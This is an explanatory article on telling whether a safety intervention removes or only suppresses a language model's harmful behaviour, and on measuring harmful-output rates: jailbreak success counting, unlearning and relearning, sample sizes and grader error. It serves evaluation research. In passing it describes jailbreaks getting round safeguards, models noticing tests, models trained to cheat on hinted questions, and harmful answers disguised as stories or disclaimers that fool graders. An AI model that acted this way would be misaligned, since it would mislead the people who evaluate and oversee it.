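# Does a safety intervention remove harmful behaviour or only hide it? Measuring harmful outputs before and after

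## What is the difference between removing a harmful behaviour and hiding it?

A safety intervention is any change a developer makes to a language model, or to the software around it, so that the model's outputs do less harm. Examples include further training, edits to the model's internals and filters on its answers. Developers usually judge the result by the harmful-output rate, which is the share of prompts on which a grader (a person, a rule or another model) labels the output harmful. They measure this rate before and after the change and report the difference.

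Suppose a developer puts 200 harmful requests to a model, and it gives a usable answer to 30 of them, which is 15%. After a round of safety training the developer puts the same 200 requests to the new version, and it answers 2, which is 1%. Assume that the fall is genuine, with the same grader applying the same standard both times. At least three different facts about the model could explain it:

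- The knowledge is gone. The model once held the facts it needed to explain, say, how to make a poison, and it no longer does.
- The tendency to use the knowledge is gone. The model could still write the explanation, but it declines wherever a request of this kind comes up.
- The tendency switches off only under conditions like those of the test. Users who phrase the request differently, or slip it into the middle of a long programming job, get the old answers.

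An intervention removes a harmful behaviour if the knowledge or tendency behind it is gone, so that the behaviour does not return under any reasonable test. It suppresses the behaviour if the harmful output stops appearing under the tested conditions but whatever produces it remains. Both can happen in one model, which may have lost the chemistry behind ten of those requests and only learned to refuse the other eighteen. The difference matters in practice because a developer who has removed dangerous knowledge can give the model to anybody, while one who has suppressed it must keep watching for the conditions that bring it back.

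### What each intervention claims to change

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model combines each prompt with the weights in a long series of calculations, whose intermediate results are called activations. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. Most safety training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples than the original one. Among other things, developers reward refusals, which are replies that decline a request.

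A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, mentions one initiative that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. If a jailbreak draws out a correct and detailed answer that the prompt did not supply, the knowledge must have been in the model all along, however often the model refuses plain requests.

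It also matters who holds the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps them and users send prompts to a service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it or run it without the developer's filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Suppression that works well in a closed service may give no protection once the weights are public.

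Interventions differ in which of these parts they affect. The earliest is data filtering, in which developers remove hazardous texts from the training data before the model learns from them. This is claimed to prevent the dangerous knowledge from ever forming. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. An earlier update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), similarly describes filtering as more promising against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. This makes sense because a model needs far more specialised reading to help with a weapon than to produce offensive text.

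Safety fine-tuning happens after the model has acquired its knowledge, and is mostly meant to change what the model tends to do. Developers may train the model on human ratings of answers, or on known jailbreaks paired with refusals. Researchers disagree about how deep the change goes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, reports the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities that it leaves in place.

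Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge, but according to the literature, it seldom does. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, write that methods which rely on fine-tuning or basic adjustments to the weights "typically mask rather than eliminate capabilities". *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, separates methods that aim at removal from those that aim only at suppression. Suppressive methods can act on the prompt, the activations or the output. In steering, for example, the developer adjusts the activations while the model is running, without changing the weights.

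An output filter does not change the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that in the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 passes certain high-risk requests to a weaker model, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. A tester who sent the same dangerous requests to both versions would presumably record quite different rates of harmful output, even though the weights are the same.

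### Capacity and disposition

The three explanations rest on an older distinction between what a system can do and what it is inclined to do. Capacity, which many papers call capability, is the knowledge or skill in the weights that makes a harmful output possible. Disposition, which many call propensity, is the tendency to produce such an output in a given kind of situation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest.

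A model's general ability and how safely it behaves can vary quite independently. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' scores for safe behaviour with their positions in a popular ranking of general ability and found a correlation of about 0.10, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

Hazardous knowledge is a capacity, and in principle a developer can delete it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", judges deletion against the model that the developer would have obtained by training on everything except the unwanted data. Making certain sentences less likely does not meet that standard, and neither does teaching the model to refuse. Meeting it is expensive, because an engineer cannot delete a fact from a model the way they would delete a record from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues,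 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly locate one fact among the weights, so the sure way to exclude a document's influence is to train a new model without it.

Leaving material out of a model's training data does not guarantee that the model cannot produce it. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because models generalise beyond their data. Similarly, a model that has lost a dangerous recipe may work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it has kept, a possibility that Barez and colleagues regard as a basic limit on unlearning for safety. Knowledge is therefore gone only if the model cannot rebuild it from what is left. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes a middle stage between suppressed outputs and true removal, where the knowledge has grown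 weaker inside the model but someone may still recover part of it.

Developers cannot remove lying and flattery by deleting the abilities behind them, because a useful model needs those abilities. Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. To do this, a model needs some grasp of what is true, some idea of what the listener will believe, and the ability to write a plausible sentence. It needs the same abilities to correct a misunderstanding, spot a fraudulent email or explain the plot of *Othello*. Flattery draws on the ability to guess what a person would like to hear, which a tactful teacher also uses. A model that understands a lie can produce one, so removing these behaviours can mean at most that the model is no longer disposed to lie or flatter. Barez and colleagues similarly think that no one can reliably correct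 a model's values by removing selected knowledge.

A recent experiment by Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) complicates this argument. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, they disabled between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights in several open-weight models, which would be about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, and kept most of their general abilities. They could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers. Evidently, models use different processes to understand harmful content and to produce it, so a developer can damage a model's ability to produce such content while sparing its ability to understand it.

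This probably doesn't mean that someone could remove a model's capacity to lie in the sense that matters. When Orgad and colleagues retrained the models on harmful examples, the harmful answers largely returned, and they concluded that the knowledge had been there throughout. Their main tests also concerned requests for things like malware and hate speech, and lying may be much more closely tied to ordinary conversation. The experiment does show that the distinction between capacity and disposition is rough, because a model with a broken route from knowledge to answer has neither lost the knowledge nor simply become unwilling to use it.

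A disposition always concerns some range of situations, which also makes removal hard to define. A model that is honest in every setting its developer has tried, but deceptive in one nobody has thought of, still has a disposition to deceive in that setting. Whether we call this removal or suppression depends on which situations count as reasonable to test. There is no neat answer, so a developer who claims removal ought to name the range of situations the claim covers.

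### Why the rate alone cannot settle the matter

A harmful-output rate depends on the conditions chosen for the test, so it can be written as *r*(*c*), where *c* covers the prompts, the setting in which they appear and the current state of the weights. The developer in the opening example measured a rate of 1% under one set of conditions, *c*₀. If the knowledge is gone, *r*(*c*) should stay close to zero however the requests are phrased, and should still be low after a little retraining. If only the tendency is gone, *r*(*c*) should stay close to zero across ordinary settings, but may rise once someone retrains the model to use what it knows. If the behaviour is only suppressed, *r*(*c*) is low near *c*₀ and higher under some other conditions. The 1% at *c*₀ is consistent with all three possibilities, and testing ten thousand more requests of the same kind would only measure that rate more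 precisely.

A model's failure to do something is generally weak evidence that it can't. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a capability can be wholly absent, partly present or robustly present, and that researchers reach conflicting conclusions about the same model depending on which samples they try.

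A low rate of harmful behaviour can also come from damage to the model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, first trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint towards a wrong answer, and then tried to train the cheating away. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the hint switched to the planted answer with it. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers cut this rate from 70.3% to 5.9%. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, an unlearning method cut it from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest of the six methods compared. But that model answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, against 45.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. It had stopped cheating because it had almost stopped giving right answers whenever a hint appeared. He and colleagues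 therefore score general ability separately, and also test whether the improvement lasts through further training.

To choose between the explanations, then, an evaluator has to change the conditions or look inside the model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) sorts safety assessments along these lines: they can concern capability or propensity, and they can examine behaviour or internals. The evidence from behaviour is lopsided. A single reliable return of the harmful output refutes a claim of removal, while its continued absence only rules out suppression of the particular kind that the evaluator looked for. Each of the main tests has its own use:

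- Real traffic: if the rate is as low in users' own conversations as it was in the test, the improvement is not confined to the test prompts.
- Changed contexts: if harmful answers come back when the prompt contains certain cues, which researchers call conditional misalignment, the tendency has not gone, and neither has whatever knowledge those answers require.
- Tests that the model does not recognise: if the rate stays low in these, the good behaviour does not depend on the model's noticing a test, something that Bengio and colleagues say models now do more often.
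- Retraining: if brief retraining restores the answers faster than a model without the knowledge could learn them (a relearning test), the knowledge was never gone.
- Inspection of internals: if the knowledge is still readable in the activations, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier that looks for one property, then deletion has failed, though the model may still have no tendency to use what it holds. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers in a similar spirit and could restore most of the supposedly lost information in most cases, which measures of the output alone had not revealed.

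## How is a harmful-output rate calculated, and when can two rates be compared?

To calculate a harmful-output rate, a grader marks each harmful answer 1 and each harmless one 0, and the tester divides the total by the number of prompts, *n*. Researchers call the result an attack success rate when the prompts are attempts to provoke harmful answers. A developer can meaningfully subtract one rate from another only if both measure the same thing.

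### What a rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use ideas from statistics and the social sciences to say what "the same thing" requires. A developer who tests 200 requests wants to learn about the requests that users have yet to send. The observed rate is therefore an estimate of a probability that nobody observes directly. Three choices define that probability:

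- the success criteria *s*, a rule that settles whether any given answer counts as harmful;
- the distribution *D*, the population of requests that the test prompts stand for;
- the conditions *C*, which include the model's settings and what an attacker may know, spend or change.

In the simplest case, with one answer per request, the probability is α = Pr[*s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1], where *P* is a request drawn from *D* and *L*(*P*) is the model's answer to it under *C*. A tester never has *s* or *D*, so they use a grader, who makes mistakes, in place of *s*, and a list of prompts, which may represent the population badly, in place of *D*.

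On this account, two rates can be compared if it makes sense to compare the probabilities behind them and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Enrolling more patients would not make those two figures comparable. Similarly, a developer who tightens the definition of "harmful" between two tests has changed *s*, so the difference between the rates no longer reflects the model alone. The same objection applies to claims that a model is weaker on one topic than on another, since test authors rarely try to make their requests equally difficult across topics.

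### One answer or the worst of many

A model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. A tester may take one answer per prompt. Alternatively, the tester may take *K* answers and count the prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of them is harmful. Papers call both results the attack success rate, although they are different quantities. If a prompt has probability *p* of drawing a harmful answer on each try, and the tries are independent, all *K* answers are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

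1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 98%. An intervention that halves *p* to 0.5% only lowers that chance to 86%. For the same change to the same model, one developer could truthfully report that harmful answers had halved, and another that the success rate over 392 tries had fallen by only 12 points. If *p* fell from 20% to 10%, the success rate over 392 tries would stay at almost 100%.

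Much of the apparent advantage of one jailbreak method over another, in a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, came from how successes were counted. The new method's developers reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from 2023, while an established method succeeded on 31%. But they generated 392 answers to each request with the new method, under varied sampling settings, and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. They generated only one answer per request with the established method. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers under each setting, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% for most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings made the answers more varied.

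These two rates can move separately because the average doesn't show how the risk is spread over the prompts. An invented model that always grants 10 of 100 harmful requests and never grants the other 90 has a one-answer rate of 10%, and fifty tries per request still give 10%. A second invented model, with a 10% chance of granting each of the 100 requests on each try, has the same one-answer rate but reaches 99.5% over fifty tries. An intervention that turned the first model into the second would leave the usual one-answer statistic unchanged but make a persistent attacker far more successful. The formula holds only for individual prompts, so it can't be used to convert a published average from one value of *K* to another.

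Chouldechova and colleagues also re-ran a comparison from a survey of 17 jailbreak methods. In the survey, each method got about 50 tries per request, but the plain requests used for comparison were made only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues made each plain request 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, they got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The survey's best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The graders differed, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but several elaborate methods seem to have done no better than repeating the plain request.

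The right rate to use depends on the threat. The one-answer rate applies to an ordinary user who asks once, and the *K*-try rate applies to someone who keeps trying, so it is sensible to report both. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) insist that researchers keep the two rates separate, partly because more tries also give the grader more chances to raise a false alarm.

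### What has to stay the same

For two rates to estimate the same quantity, the intervention should be the only thing that differs between the tests. In practice the tester has to fix at least the following:

- The system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found success on 77% of 100 requests with a system message and 47% without one. Smaller changes, such as the format around the messages or the numerical precision of the weights, moved the rate between 71% and 85%. With 100 requests some of that smaller spread may be chance, but a gap of 30 points is not.
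- The temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Many testers set it to zero, so that the model always picks the likeliest next word. A model that would grant a request 30% of the time in ordinary use may then refuse it every time.
- The number of answers per prompt and the rule for combining them.
- The permitted length of an answer. Measured success rates change with length, although Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the cause is the grader, since extra text at the end seldom makes a harmful answer harmless.
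- The reasoning budget, which is how much the model may write to itself before it answers.
- Tools, such as web search. A model may find instructions online that its weights do not hold.
- Filters on prompts and answers.
- The attacker's effort. If the tester tunes attack prompts on the old model and merely replays them on the new one, only the old model has faced a tailored attack.

If the intervention is itself a filter or a new system prompt, then that item changes and the others stay fixed.

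The reasoning budget needs particular care because it can greatly change the measured rate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful. The same fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. In a related test of whether the model sought more power or resources than its task needed, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) hid most of the change caused by fine-tuning. A developer who tested a model with reasoning off before an intervention and on afterwards could therefore report a large drop in harmful answers even if the model's weights had not changed.

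Kaplan also found that results for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Running the old and new versions side by side is therefore safer than comparing today's result with one from last year's report.

### Control arms and repeated training runs

Even with all of this fixed, a before-and-after comparison cannot show which part of the training caused the fall, because any further training changes a model. Researchers therefore add a control arm, a copy of the original model that receives the same amount of training on neutral data. Suppose safety training cuts a harmful-output rate from 15% to 6%, and an equal amount of neutral training cuts it to 11%. Then more or less any training would have produced 4 points of the 9-point fall, and the safety examples account for the other 5. If neutral training had instead raised the rate to 20%, the safety examples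 would account for a 14-point reduction, and the before-and-after comparison would understate their effect.

The second case is quite realistic. Kaplan studied how training makes models worse, and used a control arm trained on correct medical advice for the same questions as the harmful-advice models. After training on correct advice, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the original model's, and Qwen's with reasoning off was 31 points lower. Kaplan treats these figures as exploratory because he had not planned the comparisons in advance, but they agree with earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. If he had compared the harmful-advice models only with the originals, he would have blamed the harmful content for some of the drop in refusals that correct advice also causes.

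The result of training can also depend on the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run. Testing one model is enough to support a claim that this model has become safer, but to claim that a method makes models safer, the developer needs to repeat the training with several seeds and report how far the results spread. Kaplan repeated three of his fine-tunes and got similar behaviour each time. On Qwen, for example, one measure fell by 12.1 points in one run and 12.4 in the other after wholly harmful training. This is reassuring, but two runs give little information about the spread. *PACE* (2026), a study of a defence for models that use tools, compared the defence's components under only one seed, so it makes no claim that the differences would be stable under others.

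### How much of the fall could be chance?

A model's score varies between tests even when the model hasn't changed. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. A developer can measure this noise by testing the old model twice. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. Each combination was compared with itself, so the true difference was zero, but he typically found a gap of about 3 points on his 180 questions about self-interest.

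The noise comes partly from randomness in the answers and partly from the choice of prompts. Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the noise from prompt choice, because a request that is easy for one version to refuse is usually easy for the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this pairing can let testers detect differences several times smaller than they could without it.

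Here is a worked example with invented numbers. A developer sends the same 400 prompts to a model before and after an intervention, with one answer each:

| | Harmful after | Harmless after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful before | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Harmless before | 10 | 330 | 340 |
| Total | 24 | 376 | 400 |

The rate falls from 15% to 6%. Only the 56 prompts whose result changed carry information about the difference, which is (46 − 10)/400, or 9 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of a paired difference, a measure of how far the result would typically vary between repeated tests. For yes-or-no grades and a large *n*, it comes to

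√{[(46 + 10)/400 − 0.09²]/400} ≈ 1.8 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 5.4 to 12.6 points. If the developer had treated the two tests as separate samples, the interval would have run from 4.8 to 13.2 points. The developer would then have needed nearly 40% more prompts to match the precision of the paired analysis.

McNemar's test estimates how often chance alone would produce a split as uneven as the one observed. Of the 56 prompts whose result changed, 46 became harmless and 10 became harmful. If the intervention had done nothing, each of these prompts would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 800,000 tests. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The ten prompts that became harmful still need checking, because they may be new failures, or requests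 that the model occasionally grants and happened to refuse the first time.

Sampling several answers per prompt would help to tell these apart. Averaging the answers also reduces noise, while still measuring the probability that a single answer is harmful. In an example by Miller, using two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, using four cuts it by half, and no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A lower temperature changes the behaviour being tested and can shift the average. In another of his examples, a true score of 67% becomes 75%.

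These intervals all assume that the prompts are independent, but they often aren't. If the 400 prompts were 40 requests phrased ten ways each, and every phrasing of a request gave the same result, the developer would have only 40 independent observations. The interval would widen from 9 ± 3.6 points to about 9 ± 11, which includes zero change. In real cases the effect is smaller but still serious. In one reading test with grouped questions, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

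### When the count is zero

Harmful-output rates are often close to zero, where the usual formula is unreliable. If a model gives no harmful answers in 400, the formula produces a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 400 answers cannot prove that the true rate is zero. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, therefore uses Wilson intervals, which remain reasonable when rates are near 0 or 1.

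If all *n* answers in a test are harmless, the highest true rate still compatible with that result at the 95% level is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the probability of *n* harmless answers when the true rate is *p*, equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*. For 400 prompts the limit is 0.75%. At that rate, a service that received a million similar requests would give about 7,500 harmful answers. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the developer would need about 30,000 harmless answers in a row.

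### Samples too small to rank defences

Published tests are often far smaller than these calculations require. Beyer and colleagues report that common sets hold between 100 and 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a 10-point difference between two defences in such a test may not be a good reason to prefer either. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which tested security measures for healthcare assistants, gives a wider interval for 20 attacks, roughly 8% to 42% around a 20% success rate, and treats its results for individual models as indicative only.

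To see whether this affects real conclusions, Beyer and colleagues re-tested a claim from a 2024 OpenAI paper that its o1 model granted fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than existing models. They read the results for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet off a published chart. On 313 harmful requests, o1 behaved correctly on 274 and Claude on 247, a gap that chance would produce about 0.4% of the time. On 250 harmless requests, o1 behaved correctly on 232 and Claude on 222, a gap that chance would produce about 12% of the time. The public data therefore did not support the claim that o1 was better on both measures, although Beyer and colleagues think that OpenAI's larger internal tests did. They did not have the results for each prompt, so they could not run a paired test, which might have been more sensitive.

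A developer can work out the necessary size in advance. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ with a 5% risk of a false alarm, Miller's formula reduces to

*n* ≈ 7.84 × *v*/δ²,

where *v* is the variance of the paired difference on a single prompt. In the invented example *v* is about 0.13, so 400 prompts suffice to detect a fall of about 5 points, while a fall of 3 points would need about 1,150. Halving the difference always takes four times as many prompts. Kaplan calculated that his 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. To distinguish rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, which are typical of the figures that researchers report for some kinds of misbehaviour, he estimates that a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

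Beyer and colleagues accept that strong attacks are expensive to run and that 50 prompts can be enough when the effect is very large. A test of that size would clearly show the effect of a defence that cut a success rate from 90% to 10%. But it cannot rank defences that are already fairly good and differ by only a few percentage points.

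## Who decides that an output is harmful, and how can the grader distort the result?

The calculations so far treated every label as correct. But a grader assigns the labels, and the resulting error can easily be larger than the effect a developer hopes to measure. Developers mainly use keyword matching, trained classifiers, language models with a written rubric, and people as graders. These graders disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they apply different definitions of harm.

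*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which tests graders, counts an answer as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for achieving its aim. If someone asks for a bomb and the model tells them to fill a bottle with water, the answer is harmless because it is useless. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would fail. The stricter definition suits a developer who wants to know how much help an attacker gets, while the looser one comes closer to measuring the model's disposition. If an intervention made a model's instructions useless without making it refuse, the rate of harmful answers would fall close to zero under the stricter definition and stay the same under the looser one.

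Yang and colleagues tested nearly 20 graders on over 3,500 pairs of requests and answers. Each request had four harmful answers and eight harmless ones, which included refusals, warnings, off-topic replies and empty promises to help. A grader earned half a mark for a request if it scored all four harmful answers above every safe one, and up to a full mark if it also scored them above the off-topic and useless ones. This rule is harsh because one badly scored answer can lose the whole mark.

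### Keyword matching and the origins of StrongREJECT

The simplest grader searches an answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot provide" and counts the answer as harmful if it finds none, so it wrongly flags gibberish, off-topic replies and empty promises. It can also miss harmful answers, because some keyword lists include the word "illegal", which Yang and colleagues found in about 15% of harmful answers. None of the three keyword methods they tested scored above 0.005 out of 1. Another keyword detector, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

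Counting every non-refusal as harm inflated many early claims about jailbreaks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a report that translating requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They therefore built a grader, StrongREJECT, that scores usefulness as well as refusal. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal (1) or not (0), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The final score is

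(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored answers 0.484 too high on average, OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.161 too low, and StrongREJECT scored them 0.012 too high. They also found that the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make the models' answers worse. A grader that checked only for refusals would have rated those jailbreaks highly.

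A combined score can't show whether an intervention changed how often the model refuses or how well it answers. Suppose a model fully answers 40% of harmful requests and refuses the rest, for an average score of 0.4. One intervention halves the share of requests it answers, and another leaves that share alone but halves the quality of the answers. Both bring the average to 0.2, although the first changed the model's willingness to answer and the second changed its ability. For before-and-after comparisons, it is better to also report refusals and answer quality separately.

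### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples to sort answers into harmful and harmless. Those examples shape what it classes as harmful, and many classifiers seem to have learned to detect unsafe content regardless of whether it answers the request. In Yang and colleagues' test, Google's ShieldGemma classifier almost always scored the harmful answers above refusals and warnings, but rarely above irrelevant or useless replies.

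Classifiers also miss harmful content that is presented as having a respectable purpose. Some jailbreaks lead a model to present harmful content as a bad example for educational use. LlamaGuard, a classifier from Meta, gave such answers an average score of 0.082 out of 1, nearly the same as its scores for completely safe answers. This is worrying for developers because safety training could plausibly teach a model to present an answer as educational or add warnings while still including the dangerous part.

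The highest score in the test, 0.823, went to a decades-old method that counts how many words an answer shares with a known harmful answer. The best classifier scored 0.613. Word counting is a poor substitute in practice because someone must first supply a harmful answer to every request, but the result shows that classifiers are weak at judging whether an answer would help someone cause harm.

### Language models with a rubric

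A general language model can also act as the grader if it is given written instructions, and its scores depend heavily on them. Yang and colleagues tested one rubric that had a five-point scale with vague middle levels. Using it, GPT-4o gave an average of 4.66 to answers that only repeated the request, but 4.01 to harmful answers that began with a refusal and then complied. The StrongREJECT rubric has instructions to ignore disclaimers and treat irrelevant answers as refusals. Under that rubric, answers that repeated the request scored only 0.015 out of 1.

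Better instructions do not prevent every grading error. Under another rubric, an answer that agrees to help but contains nothing harmful explicitly counts as safe, yet GPT-4o gave such answers an average of 0.96 out of 1. For a request about how to steal a neighbour's puppy, it gave 1.0 to a one-line answer that promised a step-by-step guide but did not include one. It gave 0.67 to an answer that described methods of pet theft under the framing of an academic exploration.

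### People

Researchers usually treat human labels as the truth when they check other graders, but a labeller without training in chemistry can't tell whether a synthesis would work. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that someone with internet access could answer well in under an hour, which presumably leaves out the most specialised dangers.

Many answers are also ambiguous. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers, chosen to include many on which automatic graders disagreed. After settling their disagreements, they judged only 132 to be clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of these. Partial compliance is a common reason for ambiguity, so an intervention that turns full compliance into partial compliance would produce many ambiguous answers.

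Recent language models grade some material better. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, compared graders with the majority view of three people on nearly 1,000 answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with the majority about 91% of the time. Agreement was lowest on covert requests, where the three people also agreed with one another least.

### How grader errors change the rate

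Two numbers describe the errors of a grader that answers yes or no. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful outputs that it correctly flags. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Every flagged output is either harmful and caught, with probability TPR × α, or harmless and wrongly flagged, with probability FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true harmful-output rate. The expected measured rate is therefore

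TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) stay the same before and after an intervention, the measured change in the rate of harmful outputs equals the true change multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a real fall of 10 percentage points is measured as 8.5. Such a grader understates an intervention's effect, but on average it doesn't show an effect where there is none or reverse the direction of a real one.

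False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If the true rate is 1%, the same grader flags 5.85% of outputs on average, and about 85% of those are harmless. An intervention that removed all the harm would lower the measured rate only to 5%.

### When the intervention changes the grader's errors

The more serious danger in before-and-after work is that the intervention changes how the model writes, and so changes the grader's TPR or FPR. Suppose a model produces 200 harmful outputs in 1,000, both before and after safety training. Before training, the grader catches 180 of them (a TPR of 90%) and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 harmless outputs (an FPR of 5%), so the measured rate is 22%. After training, the model wraps its harmful answers in disclaimers, and the grader catches only 90 of them (a TPR of 45%) while still wrongly flagging 40 harmless outputs. The measured rate falls to 13%, although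 the model is as harmful as before. A significance test would correctly find that the fall was not due to chance, but it would have happened because the grader missed more harmful outputs.

This can happen even when the grader's overall accuracy stays constant. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but it reports 46% for the first and 60% for the second. From these figures, the grader's true positive and false positive rates work out to 76% and 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

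A change in the grader's error rate can also hide a real improvement. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a system whose success rate on ordinary tasks rises by 2 points, to 65%. If the grader recognises 90% of the old version's successes but only 87% of the new version's, the measured rate falls by 0.25 points.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether style alone could change a grader's error rates. They took 100 answers, half of which most human labellers had judged harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels agreed with the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had almost never changed whether an answer was harmful. The researchers ran four classifiers on both versions. Bullet points made little difference, but stories had a large effect on some classifiers. The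 last column below applies the formula to the classifiers' error rates, assuming 20% of outputs are truly harmful both times.

| Classifier | Missed harm, original → story | False alarms, original → story | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 35% → 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 18% → 9% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 29% → 34% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 29% → 22% |

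If an intervention did nothing except make the model write stories, its developer could report that harmful outputs had halved with ShieldGemma as the grader, but would report an increase with LLaMA Guard. The test had only 50 harmful answers, so WildGuard's 10-point increase in missed harm represents five answers. HarmBench's increase was larger, at 12 answers.

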